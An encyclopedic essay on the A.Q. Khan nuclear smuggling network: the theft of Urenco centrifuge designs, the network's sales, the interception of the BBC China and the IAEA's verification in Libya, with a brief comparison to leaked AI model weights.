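# Transfer of weapon designs and know-how in the A.Q. Khan network, and the comparison with leaked AI models

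## The Khan network and what it had to sell

The Khan network sold the means of making nuclear weapons to Iran, Libya and North Korea between the 1980s and 2003. Its central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. He worked with colleagues from the laboratory and with foreign middlemen and workshops. Some of the middlemen had earlier helped Pakistan buy what the laboratory needed. Customers could order machines, drawings, training and advice, and at least one, Libya, also received papers on how to build the explosive device itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* reports that Christopher Clary, in a master's thesis on the affair, called it "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever".

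### Uranium, centrifuges and bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ slightly in weight. Only the lighter kind, which makes up less than one per cent of the mixture, can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas extremely fast, so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in the lighter kind. Because one machine has so little effect, operators link thousands of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Power stations run on slightly enriched uranium, and a bomb needs uranium taken much further through the same process, so a plant built for either purpose can use the same machines.

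A nuclear bomb needs an explosive core of fissile material, usually highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) call producing this material "the most difficult step in building nuclear weapons" in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*. Much of the difficulty is the scale of production needed. In an earlier article, *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, they estimated that several hundred of Pakistan's first-model centrifuges would take years to make enough highly enriched uranium for a single bomb.

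A centrifuge design describes the machine that enriches uranium, while a weapon design describes the device that detonates it. Someone who has only a weapon design still lacks the uranium to put in the bomb. Newspapers have confused the two. Kerr (2004), in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*, criticized a *New York Times* reporter for writing that the CIA had accused the network of supplying Iran with "weapons components" when the agency's report concerned centrifuge parts.

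Khan's fame rests partly on this confusion. Pakistanis know him as the father of the bomb, and in October 2026 the state broadcaster, Radio Pakistan, still credited him with making the country a nuclear power, in *Death anniversary of nuclear scientist Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan today* (2026). But his field was enrichment. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, under his rival Munir Ahmad Khan, developed the country's first weapons, and Breivik and Toft conclude in *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that A.Q. Khan never took part in that work. Krepon's *The Battle of the Khans* (2012) recounts that the two men disliked each other and that Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, played them off against one another. A.Q. Khan did, however, acquire the plans of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005)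 dates the acquisition to the early 1980s.

### From Almelo to Kahuta

Khan was born in Bhopal, British India, in 1936. He moved to Pakistan in 1952 and to Europe in 1961, where he studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did work for Urenco, the consortium through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium for power stations. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo without clearance. The security rules were strict on paper, but the staff did not take them very seriously. Because Khan read several languages, he was assigned to translate secret papers on the newest German centrifuges, and late in 1974 he spent 16 days unsupervised with the papers.

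By then he had offered to work for Pakistan. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He was told that Pakistan would want him, but that he should stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO, and he seems to have seen his chance once he was working there.

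Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, the firm's technical photographer, told Dutch officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him the previous year to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had more than once been offered a free ticket to Pakistan. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into how the state had treated Veerman, reports that he telephoned anonymous warnings to FDO's parent company in 1975 and lost his job in 1978, and that the Netherlands recognised him as a whistleblower only in 2020. Dutch intelligence also suspected Khan and wanted to act, but American officials persuaded the Dutch to leave him at liberty and watch him. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975, carrying, by Laufer's account, copied centrifuge blueprints and the contact details of nearly a hundred suppliers.

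The legal proof of the theft is weaker than its fame suggests. A Dutch government working group investigated in 1979 and could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or given it to a foreign power, though it thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained such data through him. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes this wording from the edited version that parliament received in 1980. The ministries released the 1979 text only in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. Urenco's other partners were no better informed. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell London about the breach. She replied that she had the Dutch report in confidence and could not discuss its findings (Hansard,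 1980).

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret centrifuge data and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons. The criminal file has since vanished, probably in a routine clear-out. Khan maintained that everything he had used came from open publications. The machines are better evidence against him. Albright and Hinderstein report that when inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003, they recognised an obviously Dutch design with distinctive changes.

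In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories, and Khan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan had little of the industry the plant required, so he bought what he needed from the European firms whose names he had brought home. He relied heavily on friends. Henk Slebos had travelled to lectures in Delft with Khan every day in the 1960s and later worked for another of Urenco's subcontractors. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) reports that Slebos first flew to Pakistan in late 1976 and supplied Khan for almost three decades. Governments were slow to interfere. The Dutch authorities asked two companies to hold back a large order for centrifuge parts, but they had no export ban to invoke, and the companies delivered.

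Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, and its faster successor, the P-2, were both based on Urenco's designs. Laufer traces the P-1 to a German machine and Slijper mainly to Dutch ones, but both trace the P-2 to a German design. Khan's staff enriched their first uranium in April 1978, little more than two years after his return to Pakistan, but the plant at Kahuta did not run fully until 1984. Machines broke down and had to be replaced, partly because politicians wanted speed and partly because the plant had what Breivik and Toft call technical troubles "for which a solution could not be bought". Khan was still asking for help from Europe long after he had the blueprints. In 1977 Veerman showed his employers a letter in which Khan requested photographs of things that Dutch law classed as state secrets.

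Khan had what writers on technology call explicit knowledge, which is anything people can write down and copy, such as a drawing or an assembly instruction. Someone can carry a copy across a border in a suitcase, and the original owner still has the knowledge. Khan lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from one another and cannot get from documents. Kahuta's engineers had to acquire theirs while their machines were failing. Know-how, the working ability to build and run something, requires both kinds of knowledge.

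### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan began to order about twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence services noticed the quantities but could not explain them, and kept assuming he was buying only for Pakistan. As the P-2 centrifuge replaced the P-1 at Kahuta, he was left with older machines and parts that Pakistan no longer wanted. He exported some of this surplus through the same channels that had brought in the original parts. Albright and Hinderstein attribute the exports to money, pan-Islamic feeling and Khan's resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology, and add that the sales kept his foreign partners in business.

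Khan was open about what he had to sell. From 1987 his laboratory published papers on centrifuges that included details Western governments kept classified, and Khan wrote in them that he wanted "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, the laboratory's stand had brochures for nuclear products, and staff told visitors that the government had approved the export of everything on offer. In 2004 investigators found a copy of the laboratory's promotional film in Libya.

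By the late 1990s Khan was mostly a broker, and goods he sold might never pass through Pakistan. President George W. Bush described the division of labour in a February 2004 speech, published by the White House as *President Announces New Measures to Counter the Threat of WMD* (2004). Khan was director, chief scientist and principal salesman. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled the money and shipping, using a computer company as a front. Below them were agents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and workshops in countries such as Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa that each made a few of the parts. Some workshop staff knew what they were making, but others apparently did not. Employees at the Malaysian factory told police they thought their products were for the gas industry. The network had no membership list, and Breivik and Toft describe it as a web of friends, relatives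 and business partners, most of whom met in one place only once, at Tahir's wedding, which Khan paid for.

Estimates of the network's size depend on who counts as a participant. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, links it to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects states' nuclear activities, named 13 countries in connection with Libya's largest order alone. These totals matter less than a distinction IAEA inspectors drew in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) between the know-how for Libya's centrifuges, which came from a single source, and the equipment, which came from many. Many firms could make the parts, but only Khan's circle could supply the knowledge needed to turn them into a working machine.

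How much the Pakistani state knew remains in dispute. When Khan confessed, he said he had acted alone, and his government agreed. Most specialists doubt this because the army guarded his laboratory and he could use cargo planes that customs officers did not inspect. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him before he died in 2021.

The dates below follow the IAEA for Libya's dealings with Khan and Laufer for the rest.

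| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | Khan offers centrifuge technology to Libya, which declines |
| 1987 | Iran makes its first deal with the network |
| 1989–1991 | Libya agrees to its first purchase |
| 1997 | Libya receives its first complete centrifuges |
| About 1997 | Transfers to North Korea probably begin; the date is very uncertain |
| October 2003 | Authorities stop the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya |
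| December 2003 | Libya renounces its nuclear weapons programme |
| February 2004 | Khan confesses on Pakistani television |

### Four kinds of wares

Albright and Hinderstein call the mature network "one-stop shopping", and what it sold falls into four kinds. The first and bulkiest was finished machines and parts, a category that can also include workshop equipment and the uranium gas that centrifuges process. The second was drawings and manuals for building centrifuges. The third was training and advice, which included courses for the customer's technicians, the names of suppliers, and help with problems at a plant. Khan himself often travelled to consult with clients. The fourth was weapon documents, which covered the bomb itself rather than its fuel.

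An Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq seized Kuwait, describes one such offer. United Nations inspectors found it at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law after he defected in 1995. According to the memo, an intermediary who said he spoke for Khan had offered to sell designs for a nuclear weapon, help with enriching uranium and building the bomb, and materials from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. Iraq's weapon scientists feared a trap and recommended asking for a sample. Their former leaders later told inspectors that none ever came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer, and investigators in the 1990s could not determine whether the memo was authentic.

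Only the machines and parts had to travel as freight. Supplying drawings, manuals, weapon documents, training and advice is what export-control specialists call intangible transfer, meaning the transfer of knowledge rather than goods. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, argued that most of what Khan passed on was knowledge, which nobody could have detected leaving the country. Breivik and Toft answer that investigators traced large quantities of hardware into and out of Pakistan over many years. They are right about the hardware, but Musharraf's argument holds for the documents. It grew stronger with time, because the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Goods can also convey knowledge. An engineer can learn from a sample as well as from a drawing, and two P-2 machines that Libya received in 2000 were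 demonstration models.

### The comparison with AI

Copies of an AI model can also leave its owner's control. The model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. An algorithm is the method developers use to build and train a model, and compute is the processing power needed to train or run one. RAND, an American research institute, treats weights as the most important thing to protect, since a thief who takes them gets the benefit of all the data, algorithms and compute used to produce them. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that nobody can contain a model after its release and that other people can alter it to get round its safeguards. People who worry about such leaks look to the Khan case because it is a rare one in which copies of dangerous designs escaped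 control and investigators later established a good deal about what the recipients managed to do with them. The comparison is imperfect. A weapon design is useless without fissile material. Weights need compute to run, and a copied algorithm needs far more of it to train a large model, but compute, unlike highly enriched uranium, is an ordinary commercial product.

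## How intelligence agencies found the network and stopped the BBC China

Western intelligence agencies were watching Khan before he left the Netherlands in 1975, but they did not grasp how much he was selling abroad until about 2000. American and British officers then spied on the network for three years before they stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying the network's centrifuge parts to Libya.

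### Warnings before 2000

Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later described the American request to leave Khan free. *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, an article in The New World by the former American intelligence official Greg Treverton and the writer Tom Arms, quotes him and adds that the CIA made a similar request in 1986, after Khan's conviction was overturned. The article relies on Lubbers's word for both requests.

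In the 1980s the United States had another reason to leave Pakistan alone. American aid to the Afghans fighting the Soviet invasion of 1979 passed through the country. A 1985 US law, the Pressler Amendment, barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device, and presidents did so until 1990. In *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk about his book of the same name, Corera (2006) said American officials already knew a lot about Khan's purchasing network, though not necessarily that he had begun to sell. He thought closing the network then might have prevented the export business. He also blamed European governments. Most of the middlemen were Europeans whose phones and order books the authorities monitored, and one told Corera he had known somebody was watching every deal he did with Khan.

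The first known sale was of centrifuge designs, which Khan's associates sold to Iran in Dubai in 1987. The CIA had learned of it by 1989, according to The New World, but its analysts wrongly thought the sale was a one-off or had led nowhere. In the 1990s, Iran's new nuclear contacts with Russia distracted them. Other clues arrived occasionally during that decade, but Corera concluded that the agencies partly lost track of Khan just as his sales were picking up.

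### Inside the network

In the late 1990s the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, began targeting Khan's business partners. James Lawler, a specialist in recruiting foreign spies, led what the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas calls the CIA's "A.Q. Khan Nuclear Takedown Team". In an interview for WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, the journalist Douglas Frantz said that an officer known as "Mad Dog" won over a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail. Lawler explains how he got that nickname in an interview reported in ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). The New World names the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons among the informants.

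The agencies also had Khan under electronic surveillance, which began in 2000 according to Gertz (2004), a *Washington Times* reporter who drew heavily on unnamed officials. According to other accounts, they also tracked his travel and money. "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms," a CIA official said later.

In April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it was reporting that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In March 2002 it concluded that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. That July it concluded that he was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

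In 2005, a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported much the same. Its chapter *Case Study: Libya* says that by 2000 American agencies had information that centrifuge shipments from the network were destined for Libya, and that they later learned the network had also supplied Libya's weapon design. How they learned this remains classified. The commissioners could read secret files and question the analysts, so their account is more reliable than the memoirs and interviews on which much of this history is based.

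It is certainly more reliable than what officials told the press at the time. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that unnamed officials said at the end of 2003 that Libya's continuing interest in nuclear arms had surprised Washington, and insisted that the parts on the ship had not come from Pakistan. The commission's findings make the surprise hard to believe. The parts did come from Malaysia, not Pakistan, but the officials' statement hid Khan's role while he was still free and the agencies had informants to protect.

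The American agencies correctly identified what Libya had bought but overestimated its ability to use it. A 1999 intelligence estimate said Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015 at the earliest. Two years later, taking the Khan purchases into account, analysts moved that date forward to 2007, which inspections showed was unrealistic. The commission blamed a habit of treating the purchase of equipment as the ability to use it, and found that many analysts had little understanding of the science and industry a country needs to build a weapon.

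### The factory in Malaysia

In 2001 Tahir, the network's Dubai businessman, planned to make centrifuge parts in Turkey, but took the work to Malaysia instead. He chose Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, a subsidiary of a petroleum services company. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. The fullest account of what happened there is a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which draws on factory records, the staff and Tahir's recollections.

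Tahir installed Urs Tinner, one of Friedrich's sons, as the factory's technical consultant. Tinner took back each drawing once the workers had finished the part and erased the drawings stored on the factory's computer, so the factory kept none of the designs for the thousands of parts it made. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk of the computer he had used.

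SCOPE treated Tahir's order as a single job worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time. It sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Police found no document in SCOPE's files that mentioned Libya, and concluded that the managers had not known what the parts were for.

The CIA knew more than the Malaysian company's managers did. At a meeting summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the nuclear analyst David Albright said that the agency had penetrated the company. If Urs Tinner, who oversaw production there, was already helping the CIA at the time, that would explain how the agencies could follow the parts so closely. It would also mean that they let the factory run.

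### Talks with Libya

Libya was already discussing disarmament when SCOPE sent its last consignment. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) gives the most detailed chronology of the talks. Tobey, who served on President Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former officials, some of them unnamed, and relied heavily on the memoirs of George Tenet, then the CIA's director.

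In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, a senior MI6 officer flew to Washington with a message from Libya. Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, and Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, wanted to "clear the air" about their country's weapons programmes. President Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed to have intelligence officers find out whether the two Libyans were sincere. Stephen Kappes of the CIA led the American side.

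Kusa admitted at a meeting in April that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he asked for a gesture of good faith and said nothing about inspections. Kappes would concede nothing before verification, and meetings in May and August made no progress on the point. In early September Muammar Gaddafi met Kappes and his British colleague, raged at them for nearly 15 minutes, and then said he wanted to "clean the file". He objected to inspections but conceded that experts could make "visits", though nobody set a date.

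Meanwhile the agencies had learned of a cargo bound for Libya. Stopping it would alert Khan, so the Americans went to Pakistan's president, Musharraf, first. On 25 September, in a New York hotel suite, Tenet showed him drawings that should have been locked in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan was selling the country's secrets. There are two versions of Musharraf's reply, both based on the memories of CIA officials. By Tobey's account, which follows Tenet's memoir, Musharraf thanked Tenet and said he would take care of it. Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), based on an interview with Lawler, reports a much angrier reply, quoted in its headline.

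### The diversion to Taranto

The German-owned *BBC China* had loaded its cargo in Dubai and was bound for Tripoli. Officials told reporters that the agencies had learned of the shipment in September. Gertz instead credits an intercept about Khan and Tahir that reached the US National Security Agency in early October, which would have left almost no time to arrange to stop the ship.

The agencies alerted the German government, which contacted the ship's owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic, according to CBS News' *U.S. Nabbed Libya Nuke Parts*. The owner ordered the ship to an Italian port. An American warship escorted the freighter, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). It reached Taranto, in southern Italy, on 3 October according to Tobey, or 4 October according to the Malaysian police. It had been less than two days from docking in Libya.

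RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) cites an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain a list of the container numbers they wanted, and US military trucks took five containers to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. Officials told reporters that the cargo was missing from the ship's manifest, but Tobey reports that the manifest listed it as "used machine parts".

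Other goods still got through. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the ship had also carried equipment from a Turkish supplier for a workshop in Libya, and that nobody had stopped it. He said he had sent more electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that it had also arrived. The police repeated his claims as grounds for scepticism about the operation, but they had only his word. The evidence for another delivery is stronger. Gertz quotes a confidential IAEA report that a container of centrifuge parts "actually arrived in Libya in March 2004". The parts were no longer of use to Libya, which had renounced its programme three months earlier, but the agencies had missed the container despite having informants, intercepts and a list of container numbers.

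The Americans and British kept the seizure secret and used it in private diplomacy. On 6 October the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, took further evidence to Musharraf. The next day a British officer confronted the Libyans, who replied that the order predated the talks and that the people who placed it did not know about them. The Libyans then agreed to a visit by American and British experts, who were in Libya from 19 to 29 October.

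A senior intelligence official later told reporters that Libya had given the visitors extraordinary access, according to the Arms Control Association. But the people Tobey interviewed recalled that in October some of the Libyans seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty, and that the visitors packed their bags and threatened to leave to get answers. In late November Kappes produced more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans finally admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme and weapon design documents from Khan. Negotiators met in London on 16 December, and Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later to press for a clear public statement. Libya's foreign minister made the statement on 19 December.

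The agencies also pursued the suppliers. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers asked the Malaysian police for help with Tahir and SCOPE. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure also led to a later raid in Johannesburg. South African officials found a large system there for operating an array of 1,000 centrifuges in Libya.

### Who could claim the seizure

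In May 2003 President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement to help governments with interdiction, which means stopping and searching shipments on their way to the buyer. The initiative covered cargoes related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. US officials confirmed the *BBC China* operation on 31 December and presented it as a success for the initiative. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, repeated the claim in February 2004.

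Boese's 2005 article, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, disputed the claim that the Proliferation Security Initiative was responsible for stopping the BBC China. John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, told Boese that the operation was "separate" and had grown out of earlier work against the Khan network. An unnamed foreign official agreed. Tenet wrote in his memoir that the initiative had almost nothing to do with the operation. But Kappes, who worked for Tenet, told Tobey that the initiative got the ship into harbour.

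Tobey thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened without the initiative, but was easier because Germany and Italy had joined it. The facts of the diversion support him. The agencies found the cargo through their operation against Khan, and the shipowner ordered the ship to change course. The initiative created no new legal powers, and Germany had stopped such cargoes before it existed, but it may have made the two governments quicker to agree.

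### Why Libya disclosed

American officials also argued that the seizure had made Libya give up its weapons. An unnamed official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CBS News, that it had "sealed" Gaddafi's decision. The commission called the proof from the seizure a "critical factor" in his decision to open the programmes to outsiders. The timing is the best evidence for this view. Libya had resisted verification for six months, but let in foreign experts about two weeks after the confrontation. RUSI points out that the seizure also let the Americans and British show what they knew without revealing every source.

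Libya had been looking for a way out of isolation for years before the *BBC China* sailed. The United States had imposed sanctions in 1986, and the United Nations followed in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, in Scotland. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes how Libya approached the Clinton administration in the late 1990s to seek an end to the sanctions. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that Gaddafi had concluded he needed Western contracts and markets more than chemical or nuclear weapons. Miller, in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*, reports that British envoys raised the weapons with Gaddafi in 2002, while his son Saif was trying to open a back channel to London and Washington. The New World wrongly places Libya's first contact with the two governments after the seizure, which makes the seizure look like the only cause of Libya's decision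 to disarm.

Force may have played a part too. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told Gertz that Gaddafi had been trying to escape the list of rogue states without opening up, and changed course after seeing the Taliban and Saddam Hussein overthrown. The March approach, made as the Iraq war began, fits this explanation. Takeyh, a specialist on the region, rejected it and credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy. The people making these arguments were also debating whether the Iraq war had been worthwhile. The commission suggested a less political motive, that Libya had made too little progress towards a weapon for the programme to seem worth keeping.

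Separating Libya's decision to talk from its decision to tell everything resolves much of the disagreement. The seizure cannot explain why Libya came forward in March, but it helps explain why Libya admitted in December to a centrifuge programme it had still been supplying in the autumn. Until then Gaddafi may have hoped to mend relations and keep at least part of what he had bought. His handling of chemical weapons supports this reading, because there too he gave up what the other side could show it knew about. Libya declared its bulk mustard agent, but after Gaddafi fell in 2011 the new government found several hundred filled munitions that he had concealed and the American and British teams had never discovered.

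Discretion may also have mattered. Saif Gaddafi later said that the quiet handling of the ship had persuaded his father that the Americans did not mean to humiliate him.

### Watching or stopping

By October 2003 the agencies had known for more than three years that Khan was supplying Libya. Tenet defended the delay in his memoir, arguing that acting on the first scrap of intelligence removes only the visible part of a network and lets the rest grow back, so an agency must be patient enough to find the roots. The British held off for a similar reason, hoping to learn about the programmes of Khan's other customers as well.

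They also had practical reasons to wait. Corera found that American and British officials argued at length over how to stop Khan, and considered blowing up plants in Malaysia before ruling it out. Khan was a national hero under his government's protection, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Shutting one workshop would have left him free to find another. By waiting, they obtained the drawings that Tenet showed Musharraf and uncovered suppliers on three continents.

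The critics think this excuses too much. Collins and Frantz, in *Fallout*, argue that the CIA turned a blind eye to Khan for more than 25 years and that Bush's victory claim was overstated. Frantz credits the agency with brilliant spying but faults it for failing to act on what it learned. Their strongest evidence is what reached Libya after 2000. Tahir recalled that uranium gas was flown there in about 2001, and Libya received weapon design documents in late 2001 or early 2002. SCOPE started work after that. Tobey, who is sympathetic to the CIA, writes that it watched Khan so closely that he could pose little danger. That is hard to reconcile with these deliveries, and Tobey concedes that Iran benefited from its trade with the network.

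The critics have a strong case about the 1980s and 1990s, when the agencies had no plan that waiting would have helped. The choice after 2000 was harder. Libya turned out to be much further from a bomb than the CIA feared, so waiting did less harm than it might have. But the agencies chose to wait when they thought Libya could have a weapon by 2007.

The harm from waiting also depended on what Khan was selling. American and British teams removed Libya's uranium gas and its most important centrifuge parts by air in January 2004 and sent the bulkier equipment out by ship in March. But from 2002 members of the network were putting centrifuge designs on CDs in Dubai, and when Corera spoke four years later, nobody could say where the copies had gone. Eavesdroppers had also heard the middlemen talk about another customer, whom the agencies had still not identified with certainty. The case for waiting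 is fairly strong for machinery but much weaker for designs, because each month of watching allowed more copies that a later raid might not find.

### What gave the trade away

The goods alone were a poor clue to their purpose. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the seized parts could not confirm that they were centrifuge parts, because other industries could use them too. An investigator had to know about the network before they could recognise the parts.

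The agencies got only partial information from payments. Iran paid about $3 million for a shipment of used centrifuges in the mid-1990s, and Tahir said the money had arrived as cash in two briefcases. By 2002 British intelligence had identified some of the banks involved in the trade. Yet RUSI repeats a story from Tenet's memoir in which the CIA told the Libyans it believed they had paid Khan $100 million, and the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

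Intelligence agencies learned from Khan's journeys whom he was meeting and where his business had moved. The decisive information seems to have come from insiders and intercepts, which could connect an innocent-looking part to its buyer. The size of the Libyan order made such sources easier to find, because supplying a whole enrichment plant meant hiring more people and shipping far more goods than selling a set of drawings would. Albright argued that the network was detected because it had overreached.

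Designs and training left much less to find than shipments of equipment did. The CIA discovered that Khan had supplied Libya's weapon design, but the published accounts do not make clear whether the agency learned this before or after the documents arrived. Nobody stopped the documents, or the seven or eight Libyan technicians who, by Tahir's account, went to Spain twice for training on workshop equipment. In these accounts, no agency caught a drawing, a disc or a lesson on its way to a customer. The drawings Tenet showed Musharraf proved that the CIA could copy Khan's documents, but Khan and his customers still had their own copies.

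## What inspectors found in Libya

Libya is the Khan network's best-documented customer. After renouncing its weapons programme in December 2003, it let the IAEA visit its sites, read its files and question its scientists. Outsiders could then see some of the drawings and learn about the training that intelligence agencies had failed to stop. On 29 December Libyan officials gave the IAEA a four-page "time line" of more than 20 years of secret nuclear work, which inspectors spent nearly five years checking.

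In February 2004 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, gave its governing board a list of what Libya had hidden, including uranium imports, a pilot centrifuge plant and experiments that had yielded a little plutonium. In March the board declared Libya in breach of its obligations. The IAEA gave more detail in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2004), a follow-up with the same title (August 2004) and its closing report (September 2008). In all of these reports, the agency called Libya's versions of the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges L-1 and L-2.

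The IAEA was well prepared for only part of this work. Its staff had long experience of verifying uranium stocks, and years of inspections in Iraq had given it centrifuge specialists. But Kelley (2023), who took part in the Libyan inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency had few people who understood nuclear weapons. Two inspectors from nuclear-armed states, both with security clearances, read the weapon documents and used what they learned to look for workshops in Libya that could have built the device.

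Meanwhile the Americans were shipping the evidence out. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) puts the January airlift at about 55,000 pounds and the March sea shipment, which included missile equipment, at another 1,000 tons. Kelley's first lesson from Libya and two earlier cases is that nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analysed it thoroughly. The Libyan centrifuge equipment survived in American storage, where the IAEA continued to examine it.

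### How the agency checked Libya's account

Inspectors could most easily check what they could count. Libya said it had 6,367 drums of uranium ore concentrate. The Libyans spent months rearranging the drums, and the inspectors then counted exactly that number and took samples. The history of the purchases was harder to check because Libya had few records from the 1980s and early 1990s. Libya blamed the gaps on repeated reorganisations of the bodies in charge.

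Since nearly everything had come from abroad, the inspectors also investigated the sellers. They interviewed members of the network, questioned governments and manufacturers, and compared shipping and payment records with the goods. They found gaps in the timeline, which dated Libya's dealings with the network from 1995. Early in 2007, people from the network told the agency about earlier contacts, and Libya then described a meeting with Khan in 1984 and a deal in 1991. Crail of the Arms Control Association concluded in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not suggest Libya had tried to keep a weapons capability.

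Libya also said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge, but inspectors' particle samples from the floor of the test area and from P-1 parts contained traces of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. Either Libya had enriched uranium secretly or the machines had arrived contaminated. The inspectors knew that at least one P-1 casing had been in use in the supplier country until 1987. Pakistan at first shared only its own measurements, but in May 2005 it gave the agency centrifuge parts to analyse in the agency's laboratory, and the results supported Libya's account.

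The agency expressed its confidence in such conclusions with two phrases. "Consistent" meant that Libya's information agreed with itself, with the inspectors' findings and with everything else the agency knew. "Not inconsistent" meant that the agency lacked the information to confirm a statement, perhaps because the events were long past, but had no credible information against it. The second phrase is easy to misread as a roundabout version of the first, but it expresses less confidence. The agency gave these grades in 2008:

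| Libya's statement | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Its own centrifuge work up to 1992 produced no working machine | Leftover parts, particle samples, interviews | Not inconsistent |
| The 1991 deal brought drawings and parts but no complete machines | Interviews, shipping papers, Iranian witnesses | Not inconsistent |
| Its account of the P-2 order and deliveries from 2000 | The goods, particle samples, interviews, payment and shipping records | Consistent |
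| Enriched particles arrived on foreign equipment | Samples of parts from Pakistan | Consistent |
| The network delivered only about two tonnes of uranium gas | Interviews | Not inconsistent |
| Nobody acted on the weapon documents | Site visits, interviews | Not inconsistent |

The agency mostly judged Libya's statements consistent where inspectors could examine the relevant objects, and gave the weaker grade, "not inconsistent", where they depended on people's memories. But it called Libya's account of the P-2 purchases consistent, and later in the same report called Libya's statements about acquiring centrifuge technology "not inconsistent". It did not explain the change, though the later passage also seems to cover the poorly documented 1991 deal. The agency gave the programme as a whole the weaker grade too.

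### The centrifuge purchases

Libya first tried to develop its own centrifuge. A European expert helped its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never produced a working machine. During this effort, in January 1984, Khan made his first offer to sell Libya centrifuge technology. He told a senior Libyan official how a country could acquire fissile material and what resources it would need. The official thought the project was beyond Libya's scientists and industry, and Libya declined.

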